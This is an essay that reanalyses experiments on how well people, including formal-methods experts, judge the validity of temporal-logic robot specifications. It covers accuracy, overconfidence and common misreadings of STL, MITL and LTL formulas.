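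The reversal follows largely from what each answer required people to draw. A reviewer who wrongly approves an invalid specification needs only winning trajectories, which are easy to draw correctly because a sensible route to the goal often satisfies the specification. A reviewer who rightly rejects it needs a trajectory that loses while obeying every rule, and such a trajectory may have to fit through a narrow gap. In formula A, the robot has to stay in the safe area through step 20. A reviewer who spots the gap and correctly answers "invalid" may still miscount and move the robot into the third column at step 20 instead of step 21, which breaks the specification.

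The same reasoning explains the pattern on valid specifications. Every trajectory that satisfies a valid specification wins, so if a reviewer wrongly answers "invalid" and draws a losing trajectory as support, that trajectory must violate the specification.

Some people who drew without feedback therefore got the right answer with faulty evidence. Some of them may have seen a real gap and miscounted the steps. Others may have misread the specification, rejected it for a reason that didn't exist, and still earned $2. The group's 66% accuracy includes both, and separating them would require examining each drawing. The wrong approvals are more worrying, because reviewers often supported them with correct trajectories. Correct examples show that a reviewer can follow the specification, but they are poor evidence that the reviewer has searched it for failures. Hurley and colleagues suggest that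 drawing may even have focused people's attention on a small part of what the specification allowed.

The hardest question contained a negation, and only 32% of answers to it were right. That is worse than a coin toss, so the question probably misled people rather than just puzzling them. But the worst of ten questions will usually look somewhat harder than it really is, and people did about as well as usual on other questions that contained negations and were neither longer nor more deeply nested. Four participants complained about nested operators, yet neither formula length nor nesting depth significantly predicted errors. The experiment gives little guidance on which features of a formula people find hard.

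### Imagining a robot that wants to lose

Six participants described checking separately whether the robot would stay safe and whether it would reach the goal. One of them explained, "I imagined my robot was “suicidal” and was trying to get tagged." If the robot could not get tagged, this participant then considered whether it could reach the goal in time.

This way of thinking leads reviewers to ask whether the robot can lose, which is what validity depends on, instead of whether it can win. It would quickly expose the flaw in formula A, whose safety clause stops applying after step 20. A robot trying to get tagged could approach the guard after that.

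The participant's check on reaching the goal was less careful, at least as worded. A robot that *could* reach the goal in time might still wander until time runs out, and the specification is valid only if it rules that out. The adversarial question is whether a robot trying to waste time could miss the deadline. Under formula A it couldn't, because the first clause requires the robot to arrive by step 30.

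Hurley and colleagues don't report how well this participant scored, so the remark is a promising idea and not evidence that the method works. It does suggest changing the drawing task so that reviewers first spend some time trying to make the robot lose, and answer "valid" only if they fail. Under the 2024 requirement, people leaning toward "valid" instead had to collect three more reasons to believe it.

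### How much the null result can show

The experiment had about 15 people in each group, and scores varied by about 15 percentage points from person to person, so it was likely to detect only a large effect. It would have about an 80% chance of showing a significant difference if the true gap were roughly 15 points. If drawing raised accuracy by 5 points, the observed difference between the control group and the group with feedback, an experiment like this one would detect the gain only about one time in seven. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 140 people in each group.

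The observed 5-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points worse to 16 points better. The results are therefore compatible with a slight harm, no benefit, or a gain that many employers would consider worth an extra 20 minutes. Drawing is unlikely to solve the problem, though, because even at the top of that range reviewers would still get roughly one specification in five wrong.

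Several details of the design could have hidden a modest benefit:

- Everyone had scratch paper, so some people in the control group may have sketched trajectories anyway, as Hurley and colleagues acknowledge.
- The researchers excluded four of the 17 people in the control group and only one of the 16 who drew with feedback. If drawing with feedback keeps people from giving up, excluding those who gave up removes part of its benefit. Had all eight excluded people scored 50%, including them would widen the gap between these two groups from 5 points to about 7.
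- People who drew with feedback gave up on eight of their 160 questions. Scoring all eight guesses as wrong, when about half would have been right by luck, probably cost this group a point or two.

The two-minute cutoff may have biased the comparison in the opposite direction, because it was stricter than the control group's one-minute cutoff and so may have removed more weak performers from the drawing groups. However, drawing takes time, so two minutes of drawing does not obviously require more effort than one minute of reading.

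Hurley and colleagues' main caveat is that each participant took part in only one session, and they call for experiments over several sessions. Much of the research that finds strong effects of active learning follows students for a semester or longer, and single-session studies have had mixed results. Experiments over several sessions would better test active learning as a teaching method. The 2024 experiment mostly tested drawing as a checking procedure, because participants had little time to learn and the software's feedback covered only whether their trajectories satisfied the specification.

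The main statistical test in the paper also contains an error. Hurley and colleagues compared the three groups with an F test, which measures how much group averages differ relative to the variation within groups, and report F(2, 42) = 0.0804 with p = 0.453. For three groups, the two numbers determine each other:

$$p = \left(1 + \frac{2F}{42}\right)^{-21}.$$

An F of 0.0804 gives p = 0.92, while an F of 0.804 gives p = 0.45, so the authors probably misplaced a decimal point. The preprint that Hurley and colleagues posted in July 2024 has the same numbers, so the peer reviewers missed the mistake.

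The number 42 is also puzzling. It should equal the number of people analyzed minus the number of groups, which implies 45 people. But the reported exclusions leave 43 people, which would make the number 40. Recalculating the test from the published averages and standard deviations for those 43 gives an F of about 0.4 and a p of about 0.66. None of these versions comes close to a significant difference, so the conclusion stands, but it is unclear exactly whose answers went into the test.

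### Why the bias toward "valid" did not reappear

The 2024 results showed no significant sign of the 2023 tendency to answer "valid", partly because there was less data. The 43 remaining participants gave 430 answers, and if half of those concerned valid specifications, the experiment could easily have missed an accuracy gap of less than about 13 points.

The 2024 experiment also offered only two answers, so a person who rejected a losing specification for the wrong reason got credit, unlike in 2023. This change alone would raise accuracy on invalid specifications and narrow the gap, even if people were just as inclined to approve as before.

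Drawing also changed how much work each answer took. In 2023, reviewers could answer "valid" with no more effort than "invalid", and Siu and colleagues thought agreeing was mentally easier. In the 2024 drawing groups, "valid" required three trajectories and "invalid" only one. A person who drew without feedback and wanted to finish quickly could send the robot into a guard, submit that trajectory and answer "invalid".

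People who drew with feedback couldn't take this shortcut, but they may still have answered "valid" most of the time. The software accepted 398 of their trajectories, and they answered 152 questions without giving up, which is about 2.6 trajectories per question, close to the three needed for "valid". The published totals would also fit if they had drawn several winning trajectories before finding a losing one.

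The regression Hurley and colleagues describe tested for an effect of validity across all three groups together. If people with feedback approved too much and people without it rejected too much, the two errors could cancel. Only the control group worked under conditions similar to those of 2023, and it supplied just 130 answers. The 2024 result therefore only slightly weakens the case for a general bias.

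### Why 45% and 65% are not directly comparable

Most of the increase from 45% to 65% between the two experiments could come from changes in the task.

| | Siu and colleagues (2023) | Hurley and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to choose from | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |
| Depth of nesting | 2–4 | 3–5 |
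| Format | Formula, text or decision tree | Operators written as words |
| Goal of the game | Capture a flag and bring it home | Reach a goal within 30 steps |
| Pay per right answer | $0.67, plus $25 for the best score | $2 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

The number of answers makes the biggest difference. A rough way to correct for it is to assume that people know the answer to some questions and guess at random on the rest. If a is the measured accuracy and c the accuracy of guessing, the share of questions that people know is

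$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

This gives 18% for 2023 and 30% for 2024, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The 2024 control group, which only read and answered as in 2023, comes out at 24%. The correction is crude, because people in 2023 clearly did not guess evenly among the three answers, but it shows that the change in format accounts for much of the apparent improvement.

Among the other changes in 2024, the simpler game, the higher pay per answer, the shorter session and the exclusion of people who had given up should all have raised accuracy. The longer and more deeply nested specifications should have lowered it, if complexity matters at all. Nobody has tested the same specifications, maps and answer choices with and without each change, so their separate effects are unknown.

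### Data and replication

Hurley and colleagues did not release their raw data or code with the paper. They said they still had to remove personal information from the data and clean up the code, and they planned to publish at least the code by the end of 2024. The conference's entry for the paper has no correction or link to data. As of October 2026, they appear not to have released the data or code or run a follow-up experiment, and no other team appears to have replicated the study.

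The data would settle several of the open points with little extra work. Accuracy on valid and invalid specifications within each group would show whether people who drew with feedback still approved too readily, and the list of participants in the main test would explain the number 42. Testing whether drawing produces a gain of 5 points would take a new and much larger experiment.

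## Expertise and confidence in the two experiments

The most worrying result of the 2023 experiment concerns the participants who knew formal methods, though the experiment is often cited for its low average score. MIT News reported that people with earlier training did only slightly better than novices and were far more confident, whether or not they were right. A year later, Hurley and colleagues wrote that expertise raises confidence substantially and accuracy slightly and, "critically, decouples accuracy from confidence". In their results, Siu and colleagues wrote that the data were consistent with participants familiar with formal methods being equally confident when right and when wrong, but their abstract and discussion state this without that caution.

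If the stronger version is true, a specialist who feels sure about a specification gives no more assurance than one who feels unsure. The data support some parts of that version much better than others.

### Who counted as an expert

In both experiments, participants rated their own familiarity with formal methods from 1 to 5, with no test of their knowledge, and those who chose 4 or 5 counted as familiar. Thirteen of the 62 participants met that threshold in 2023, and seven participants did in 2024.

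Both teams checked familiarity ratings against what people wrote about their experience. They lowered ratings that the written explanations did not support, but raised none. In 2023, for example, some participants counted everyday arithmetic as knowledge of formal logic, and others thought that speaking several languages made them familiar with linguistics and natural language processing. The check removed people who had overrated themselves from the familiar group, but a modest specialist who chose 3 stayed in the unfamiliar group. Misclassifying specialists this way would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

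The rating also covered all of formal methods, so someone who proves programs correct for a living could deserve a 5 without having read an STL formula. Siu and colleagues emailed formal methods research groups to find specialists, but they used the ratings, not the mailing list, to decide who belonged in the familiar group. An "expert" in these experiments is therefore someone who credibly claimed to know formal methods. An employer would apply a stricter standard when choosing someone to approve a robot's specification.

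In the 2024 experiment, average familiarity after the corrections was 2.00 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.26, and Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that experts were underrepresented. The experiment had three main groups and a small think-aloud group, so there were only about two experts per group.

### How much familiarity helped in 2023

Siu and colleagues measured the link between familiarity and score with a rank correlation, which ranks people by familiarity and by score and measures how well the two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.279 (p = 0.019). Its square is about 0.08, so familiarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in the score ranks.

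With 62 people, a correlation of 0.279 normally gives a p-value of about 0.028 instead of 0.019. This difference matters little because both values are below 0.05. The uncertainty about the correlation matters more. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to about 0.5, so the true correlation could be negligible or fairly strong.

The association with familiarity looked much more certain in the logistic regression (p < 0.001), but if that analysis treated each person's 30 answers as independent, its margin of error should probably have been more than twice as wide, given how much people's scores differed. The rank correlation is safer to rely on because it uses one score per person.

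Siu and colleagues plotted everyone's scores but gave no average for the familiar group, so "slightly better" has no number attached to it. The correlation allows a rough estimate, which does not appear in the paper. Suppose scores rise steadily with familiarity. The 13 familiar people, as the top fifth of the ratings, would then be between 1.7 and 2.5 standard deviations of familiarity above everyone else, depending on how the ratings were spread. Multiplying this by the correlation and by the 20-point standard deviation of the scores gives

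$$0.279 \times 20 \times (1.7 \text{ to } 2.5) \approx 10 \text{ to } 14 \text{ points}.$$

The familiar group would then have averaged about 55% and the others about 42%, a difference of three or four right answers out of 30. That is more than "slightly" suggests. But the correlation is uncertain, so the true gap could be anywhere from one to about 25 percentage points.

Even a gap of 25 points would put the familiar group's average at only about 65%, so the claim that experts were inaccurate at this task is fairly safe. The average is a poor guide to any one expert's accuracy, though, because scores varied considerably within the group, as Siu and colleagues note.

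They also compared how often the two groups gave each of the three answers, right or wrong, and found no significant differences. The closest to significance was the answer "invalid because no plan is possible" (p = 0.025, against a threshold of 0.017 after correcting for three tests). So there is no sign that familiar people were less inclined to approve specifications. But with groups of 13 and 49, the comparison would reliably detect only a very large difference, about one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in caution.

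The higher scores may also reflect effort rather than familiarity. A formal methods researcher who answers an email about an experiment on formal specifications is probably interested in the subject and may have tried harder than a volunteer from the general pool. This matters because an employer can get more effort from a reviewer without hiring a specialist.

### Separating skill from luck

Any test score is partly luck, and short tests contain more of it. If everyone has the same chance p of getting a question right and answers n questions, luck alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of

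$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 30 | 10 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Spread expected from luck alone | 9 points | 15 points |
| Spread observed | 20 points | 15 points |

For 2023, the observed spread was 20 points, and luck alone would produce a spread of about 9, which leaves a real spread of about 18 points (√(20² − 9²)). Some of this probably reflects effort rather than skill. Luck accounts for about a fifth of the total variation and familiarity with formal methods for about 8%, so most of it remains unexplained.

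In 2024, luck alone would account for the whole observed spread in scores, but the participants may still have differed in skill. A ten-question test can hardly distinguish skill from luck. With 43 people, the true spread of such scores could be anywhere from about 12 to 19 points, so luck could hide real differences of up to about 12 points.

Hurley and colleagues found no effect of familiarity on score in 2024, with either the original ratings or the lowered ones. But if familiarity had been linked to scores as strongly as in 2023, an experiment with 43 people would have detected the link less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 100 people. The real chance of detecting it was even lower, because luck affected scores more in 2024 than in 2023, which weakens any correlation with them.

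A direct comparison between the seven experts and everyone else would have been even less sensitive. It could reliably detect only a gap of about 17 points or more, which is larger than the gap estimated for 2023. The two experiments therefore don't conflict on expertise. The 2023 result suggests a modest, uncertain benefit, and the 2024 result adds almost no evidence for or against it.

Hurley and colleagues saw a strong link between score and experience in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) among the people who only read the specifications. The rank correlation in this control group was 0.599, but its p-value of 0.030 did not meet their corrected significance threshold of 0.016. The link appeared weaker in the groups that drew trajectories. The researchers suggest that drawing may help people with little STEM background catch up, but add that the control group had too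 few such people to test this.

The scores of the 13 people in the control group had a standard deviation of 13 points, slightly less than luck alone would produce. If most of the variation was luck, STEM experience could not really have predicted so much of it, and the correlation of 0.599 between experience and score was probably partly a coincidence.

### Kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates them using the example of a quiz. A student who thinks she got five questions right when she got three has overestimated herself. If she believes she came first in a class where half the students beat her, she has ranked herself too high, which the paper calls overplacement. Overprecision is being too certain. A group of a hundred students is overprecise if each is at least 90% sure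 of having scored below 5 and 20 of them scored above it.

These errors don't always go together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores and also to believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming any vanity. A person who has just finished a test has an expectation from before the test and an unreliable impression of how it went, and sensibly combines them:

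$$\text{estimated score} = w \times \text{expected score} + (1 - w) \times \text{impression}.$$

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and rises as the impression becomes less reliable. If the test is harder than expected, the estimate stays too high. For example, a hypothetical reviewer who expects to score 80%, actually scores 50%, and gives equal weight to the expectation and an accurate impression will estimate 65%, which is 15 points too high.

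Prior expectations may help explain the specialists' overconfidence. A formal methods researcher can reasonably expect a high score on questions about formal specifications, while a member of the public may expect a low one. If both then score about 50% and have only a vague sense of how they did, the researcher will overestimate more. Neither experiment measured how well participants expected to do beforehand, so this is only a plausible explanation.

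The experiments measured only some forms of overconfidence. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, a method that Moore and Healy say cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. For example, someone who is too sure of their answer when asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone has both overestimated their chance of being right and been too certain. Neither experiment asked participants how they compared with others, so there is no evidence on overplacement.

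### Calibration and resolution

A reviewer's confidence can mislead people who rely on it if it has poor calibration or poor resolution. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they say they are 80% sure of. Resolution is how much higher a person's confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones.

Confidence ratings can be well calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, or useful for this but badly calibrated. A reviewer who is right on 45% of cases and claims 45% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't help anyone find the mistakes. A reviewer who claims 95% on every right answer and 85% on every wrong one is badly calibrated if half the answers are wrong, but a supervisor could use the ratings to find every error.

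Both experiments asked participants to rate their confidence on a five-point scale, which in 2023 ran from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Comparing the ratings on right and wrong answers can show poor resolution, but the scale can't give a calibration error. *Overconfidence* describes overconfidence as confidence beyond what a person deserves, so measuring it requires a benchmark in the same units. Accuracy is a percentage, but a rating of 4 can't be converted to one because participants may mean different things by "confident".

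Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for probabilities. In a study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, participants chose between two answers and stated the probability that they were right, from 50% to 100%. These probabilities were systematically higher than the participants' accuracy. The 2023 experiment had three answers, so its scale would start at 33%.

Hurley and colleagues used "calibration" differently when they predicted that drawing trajectories would improve it. They tested the prediction with the correlation between participants' confidence and accuracy, which shows whether more confident people scored higher. The correlation could be perfect even if every participant was far too confident.

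### Confidence on right and wrong answers in 2023

Siu and colleagues averaged each participant's confidence separately for right and wrong answers, then compared the two averages within participants using paired t-tests. They again report the size of the difference as Cohen's d.

| Group | People | p-value | Cohen's d | Within-person effect implied by the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 62 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
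| Unfamiliar with formal methods | 49 | 0.002 | 0.123 | 0.47 |
| Familiar with formal methods | 13 | Not significant | Not reported | Not reported |

They found that people overall were slightly more confident when right than when wrong, a difference they call detectable but "operationally negligible", meaning too small to help in practice. They describe the familiar group's confidence as very high, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers.

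The last column of the table is not in the paper. It gives the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across people, calculated from the paired test's p-value and the number of people. This ratio is 0.37 for everyone and 0.47 for the unfamiliar group, which are moderate effects. The published values of d are much smaller and can't be the same ratio, since a ratio of 0.09 with 62 people would give a p-value of about 0.48.

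The likely explanation is that Siu and colleagues divided the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers by the variation in confidence between people, which was large. Some participants were confident about nearly everything and others about almost nothing. For both sets of figures to be true, each person's average confidence must have been almost the same on right and wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.97 between the two averages across the 62 people. Confidence ratings depended mostly on the participant and hardly at all on whether the answer was right.

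The unfamiliar participants had some sense of when they were wrong. This sense was faint but fairly consistent from person to person. If people's average confidence ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 on the five-point scale, which is a guess, this group would have rated its right answers a tenth of a point higher than its wrong ones. If a reviewer's ratings also varied by about one point from question to question, a supervisor who compared one of the reviewer's right answers with a wrong one and trusted the higher-rated one would pick the right answer about 53% of the time.

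### Whether experts were equally confident when wrong

The lack of a significant difference among the familiar participants could mean that their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, or that 13 people were too few to reveal a link. Siu and colleagues did not calculate how likely their test was to find a difference, but the published figures allow an estimate. If the link was as weak among the familiar participants as among the unfamiliar ones (0.47), a test with 13 people would detect it about one time in three. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 40 familiar participants.

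The within-person effect falls from 0.47 for the 49 unfamiliar participants to 0.37 for all 62. This is the drop one would expect if the familiar participants contributed nothing (0.47 × 49/62 = 0.37), so their own average gap was probably close to zero. The evidence does lean toward the paper's interpretation.

Hurley and colleagues present it as a finding that expertise removes the link between confidence and accuracy, but their data support this only as a reasonable hypothesis. With 13 people, an observed effect of zero is compatible with a true effect anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6, a range that includes the other group's 0.47. Their claim requires evidence that the two groups differ from each other, and a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't show that. Comparing 0.47 with zero for groups of these sizes gives a p-value of about 0.14.

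The scale may also have hidden a difference. Someone who rates their confidence in most answers as 5 can't give a higher rating to the ones they are surest of, so a group with very high confidence will show a small gap even if its members feel more certain of some answers than others. A percentage scale would let people distinguish 85% confidence from 99%.

Another problem with the claim that experts were *more* confident is that familiarity and confidence were both self-rated on five-point scales. People have habits in using such scales, as the correlation of 0.97 suggests, and someone who likes to choose high numbers will tend to report both high familiarity and high confidence, which alone would produce a link between the two. Lowering the inflated familiarity ratings should have reduced this effect, but only for people whose written explanations revealed the inflation. Siu and colleagues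 also report no statistical test of whether the familiar group was more confident than the rest, so the size and certainty of that difference are unknown.

### Confidence in the 2024 experiment

Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in any of their three groups. Average confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups either (p = 0.699). Each person's average confidence correlated positively with their total score in all three groups, but not significantly after correction. The strongest correlation was 0.55, in the control group.

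The 2024 tests were weaker than the 2023 tests because they were independent t-tests, which treat the ratings on right answers and the ratings on wrong answers as if they came from different people. This ignores the comparison within each person, without which the 2023 tests could not have found such a small difference. With 15 people and a difference as small as the one in 2023, an independent test would reach significance about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no difference. A paired test on the same 15 people would have reached significance perhaps a third of the time.

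One group, the people who drew trajectories without feedback, came close to a significant difference, with p = 0.040 against a corrected threshold of 0.016. Hurley and colleagues suggest that this kind of drawing could be a promising way to improve confidence calibration, which in the terms used here would be an improvement in resolution. The idea makes sense, because a person who struggles to construct an example might notice and become less sure. But if there were no real effect, at least one of three tests would still produce a p-value of 0.040 or lower about 12% of the time. Each person also answered only ten questions, so their average confidence on wrong answers often rested on three or four ratings.

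In the 2024 experiment, people with more STEM experience were more confident, and the link was stronger on the answers they got wrong (a rank correlation of 0.530) than on the answers they got right (0.320). More experienced people therefore had a smaller gap between their confidence when right and their confidence when wrong, or possibly no gap. The 2023 experiment, which had different participants, suggested a similar pattern among formal methods experts, although STEM experience is a much broader category.

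The significance of the difference between the correlations of 0.530 and 0.320 depends on how strongly participants' two confidence averages correlated with each other, which Hurley and colleagues do not report. If that correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, the p-value for the difference is between 0.02 and 0.09, which is suggestive at best. The published p-value for the 0.530 correlation is 0.003, which would fit a sample of about 29 people. For 43 people it should be about 0.0003, so the published value is probably missing a zero.

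Hurley and colleagues interpret the STEM result more favorably, writing that the higher confidence "is substantiated by better performance". Their own analysis gives this little support, since they found no significant effect of STEM background on scores. Better average performance would also not explain why the association between experience and confidence was strongest for wrong answers.

### What the familiar group's high confidence shows

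The familiar participants were probably overconfident in the ordinary sense of the word, though nobody can say by how much. They gave very high confidence ratings but were probably right only a little more than half the time. Those ratings would be well calibrated only if participants used "confident" to mean they had about an even chance of being right. Few people use the word that way, and a participant who thought the odds were about even could have chosen a number in the middle of the scale.

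This argument is stronger than the one about right and wrong answers because it needs only the group's high average confidence and modest accuracy, and doesn't depend on detecting a small difference among 13 people. It would fail if the familiar group had scored around 80%, but a correlation of 0.279 with an overall average of 45% makes that very unlikely.

The overestimation also doesn't show that experts differ from other people. Moore and Healy would predict it for almost anyone who takes a test that turns out harder than expected, and several participants in 2023 said the experiment was harder than they had expected. To show that training in formal methods makes overconfidence worse, researchers would need to compare trained and untrained people with similar scores, and 13 specialists are too few for that.

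The 2023 data could settle much of this without new participants. They contain the share of correct answers at each point on the confidence scale, separately for the familiar and unfamiliar groups. If familiar participants were right on 55% of the answers they marked "very confident" and on 55% of those they marked lower, their confidence was of no use in that experiment. If the figures were 65% and 40%, a supervisor could have made some use of it.

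## How trained users fare with related temporal logics

Too few specialists took part in the two STL experiments to show much about specialists in general. Researchers have tested more trained people on closely related logics, though mostly with small formulas and never on whether every run a formula allows is acceptable. The closest of these logics is metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which has the same timed operators as STL but applies them to statements that are true or false. Replacing each comparison in an STL formula, such as "speed > 100", with a label such as p turns it into an MITL formula.

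### Writing timed formulas from English requirements

In April 2015, Fainekos (2015), a computer scientist at Arizona State University, emailed experts to ask them to take a survey of at most 30 minutes. He wanted to know whether people without training in formal methods could use a graphical tool to express requirements as accurately as expert users of metric temporal logic, which includes MITL.

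Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe what appears to be the same survey, in which respondents with a working knowledge of temporal logic translated English requirements into MITL. The researchers call the results preliminary and give neither the number of respondents nor an error rate, so the survey shows that trained people make mistakes in MITL but not how often.

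They describe one respondent's answer in detail. The requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a car's speed v goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote

$$F_{[0,\,30]}\big((v > 100) \rightarrow G_{[0,\,20]}(v > 100)\big).$$

This formula is true of every possible drive. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the condition before the arrow is false at that moment, which makes the whole "if … then" statement true. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the part after the arrow is true at time 0. A correct formula is $F_{[0,\,30]}\,G_{[0,\,20]}(v > 100)$. The arrow works inside "always", where it means "whenever this happens, that must follow", but inside "eventually" it almost never does what the writer wants, and "and" is usually the right choice.

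Someone using the graphical tool, ViSpec, made exactly the same mistake on the same requirement, so the tool was not to blame for it. The other errors that Dokhanchi and colleagues print also come from ViSpec users. One requirement was that at every point in the first 40 seconds, the speed will go over 100 within the next 10 seconds. The correct formula is $G_{[0,\,40]}\,F_{[0,\,10]}(v > 100)$, which lets the speed drop as long as it keeps coming back. A user produced

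$$G_{[0,\,40]}(v > 100) \;\text{ and }\; G_{[0,\,40]}\,F_{[0,\,10]}(v > 100),$$

which requires the car to stay above 100 for the full 40 seconds.

The researchers seem to have made the first mistake themselves. One of their four requirements for a simulated automatic transmission is that within 10 seconds the speed is more than 80 and from then on the engine speed stays below 4,500. They write this as $F_{[0,\,10]}((v \ge 80) \rightarrow G_{[0,\,30]}(\omega \le 4500))$, again with an arrow where the English has "and". A car that starts from a standstill satisfies this formula at time 0, because its speed is below 80. The arrow is unlikely to be a misprint, because their later analysis treats "v ≥ 80" as the condition of an "if … then" statement. These are single cases, but the people involved are the kind of specialist an employer would hire to approve a specification.

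### What automatic checks catch

Dokhanchi and colleagues built a program that looks for signs of such errors in the formula itself. It runs three checks in order, each using a solver to test whether some formula can be satisfied.

1. It tests the formula and its negation. If nothing can satisfy the formula, no system can meet it, and if nothing can satisfy the negation, every system meets it. The researchers call this a validity check, a third meaning of the word.
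2. It looks for redundant parts. Where a formula joins several requirements with "and", the program asks whether the others already imply each one.
3. It looks for parts that never take effect, by replacing one comparison at a time with "false". If the original formula still implies the altered one, the comparison made no difference. In "the speed is above 100, or it goes above 80 within 10 seconds", the first half is idle, because a car doing more than 100 is already doing more than 80.

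The third check works only if the program accounts for how the comparisons overlap, so it first divides speeds into separate ranges, here above 100 and from 80 to 100.

The researchers ran the program on 87 formulas from an earlier study of ViSpec. That study's 30 participants were 20 university members with little or no experience of requirements and 10 people from industry who worked with requirements but did not necessarily know formal logic. Five formulas failed the first check, nine the second and five the third, and the other 68 passed. The 22% that failed is not an error rate for trained users, since most of the participants had no training and some of the formulas that passed were also wrong. Checking one formula took about 11 hours, although four others the researchers list took between 7 seconds and about two minutes.

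A formula can pass all three checks and still be wrong because the program examines only the formula, not the English requirement. The mistaken formula for the projector blind passes because it can be true, can be false, and has no idle parts. The invalid formulas A and C in the constructed example would pass too, because the program has no information about the guard or how the robot moves.

The program's advice can also leave an error in place. For the formula that kept the car above 100 throughout, it reported that the second clause was redundant, but that clause was the correct formula. A user who deleted it would be left with $G_{[0,\,40]}(v > 100)$, which is still wrong and now passes every check. The report is useful only if it prompts the user to ask why two clauses meant to express different requirements overlap.

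Dokhanchi and colleagues added a check that uses recorded runs. A rule such as "whenever a request arrives, a reply follows within 10 seconds" holds in any run without requests, so such a run doesn't test the rule. On the transmission simulation, 1,996 of 2,000 runs never reached a speed of 80 in the first 10 seconds. All of those runs violate the English requirement but satisfy the printed formula. The researchers interpret the figure as a reason to look for better test runs, but it was also a sign that the formula might not match the requirement.

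### Students and researchers reading linear temporal logic

The most complete evidence on trained people comes from LTL, the older logic without deadlines. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a research talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of LTL, noticed the mistake.

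The researchers collected answers in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them, which showed where people disagreed. In the second, 57 students from the next year's course answered 19 questions, most of them developed from the first round. In the third, 29 researchers who had already met LTL each answered nine questions. Twenty-two of them worked at least partly in formal methods, and almost half worked in AI or machine learning. In the fourth, 11 more students explained their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could tell wrong ideas from slips.

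For each question, people translated a short formula into English, translated English into a formula, or said whether a given run satisfied a formula (trace checking). Most questions concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights, each of which could be on or off in each state of a run.

| | Trace checking wrong | Formula to English wrong | English to formula wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students (round 2) | at least 12% | 23% | 47% |
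| 29 researchers (round 3) | at least 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud (round 4) | at least 14% | 24% | 47% |

Greenman and colleagues report the figures in the two translation columns. The trace-checking figures come from dividing the errors they classified by the number of answers, so they leave out any wrong answers that were not classified. The yes-or-no format also makes trace-checking performance look better.

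Researchers and students both made errors about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. This favors reviewers, who mostly read. But researchers still misread about one formula in seven, even though the formulas usually had only two to five operators. The specifications in the STL experiments were much longer.

Researchers did better than students on all three tasks, which is the best evidence so far that experience helps. The gap in writing formulas is somewhat inflated, because the third round used clearer wording for several questions. Answers that fitted a reasonable but unintended reading fell from 18 to one, which could explain about five points of the 19-point gap. The 28% error rate rests on only 58 answers, so the true figure could be from about 18% to 40%. Even 18% would be a high error rate for people who write specifications that nobody else checks.

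### The common misreadings

Greenman and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into categories, and two people who classified the same answers independently agreed almost perfectly. LTL has an extra operator, X, which refers to the next state. These were the main misconceptions:

- "Red until Blue" requires Blue to come on at some point. Many people thought Red could stay on forever instead. This produced 29 wrong answers from the 57 students in trace checking and nine from the 11 who thought aloud, but only two from the researchers, who each saw only some of the questions.
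- "(Red until Blue) and always Red" means that Red is always on and Blue comes on at some point. Some people called it impossible, because they believed Red had to go off when Blue came on.
- "Red" on its own refers only to the first state. Some people accepted runs in which Red came on later, as if the formula began with "eventually".
- "Whenever Red is on, Blue is on then or later" is $G(\text{Red} \rightarrow F\,\text{Blue})$. Without the G, the formula restricts only the first state. A missing "always" was the most common error in writing formulas, with 47 cases among the 57 students and seven among the researchers.
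- "Red stays on until Blue, and Green is on at that moment or later" is $\text{Red}\;U\;(\text{Blue and } F\,\text{Green})$. Writing "(Red until Blue) and eventually Green" allows Green to come on and go off before Blue appears.
- "Red is on in exactly one state" tempted people to write $F(\text{Red and } X\,G\,\text{not Red})$. This allows Red to flash several times before it finally stays off, because "eventually" can pick out the last flash. A correct formula is $F\,\text{Red}\;\text{and}\;G(\text{Red} \rightarrow X\,G\,\text{not Red})$.

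People who make the last error expect "eventually" to mean the first time something happens. Two formal methods researchers made it, as did 15 students in the second and fourth rounds, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

The errors with "until" don't apply to the 2024 STL experiment, whose formulas used only F and G, but the others apply directly. Several of these, including the missing "always" and the misplaced arrow in MITL, produce formulas that are too permissive. Reviewers in the 2023 STL experiment were worst at spotting overly permissive specifications, so reviewers may tend to miss the errors that trained authors tend to make.

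Greenman and colleagues mistakenly describe a common wrong answer, $(G\,\text{Red})\;U\;(\text{not Red})$, as impossible to satisfy. By the definition of "until" in their appendix, any run in which Red is off in the first state satisfies it.

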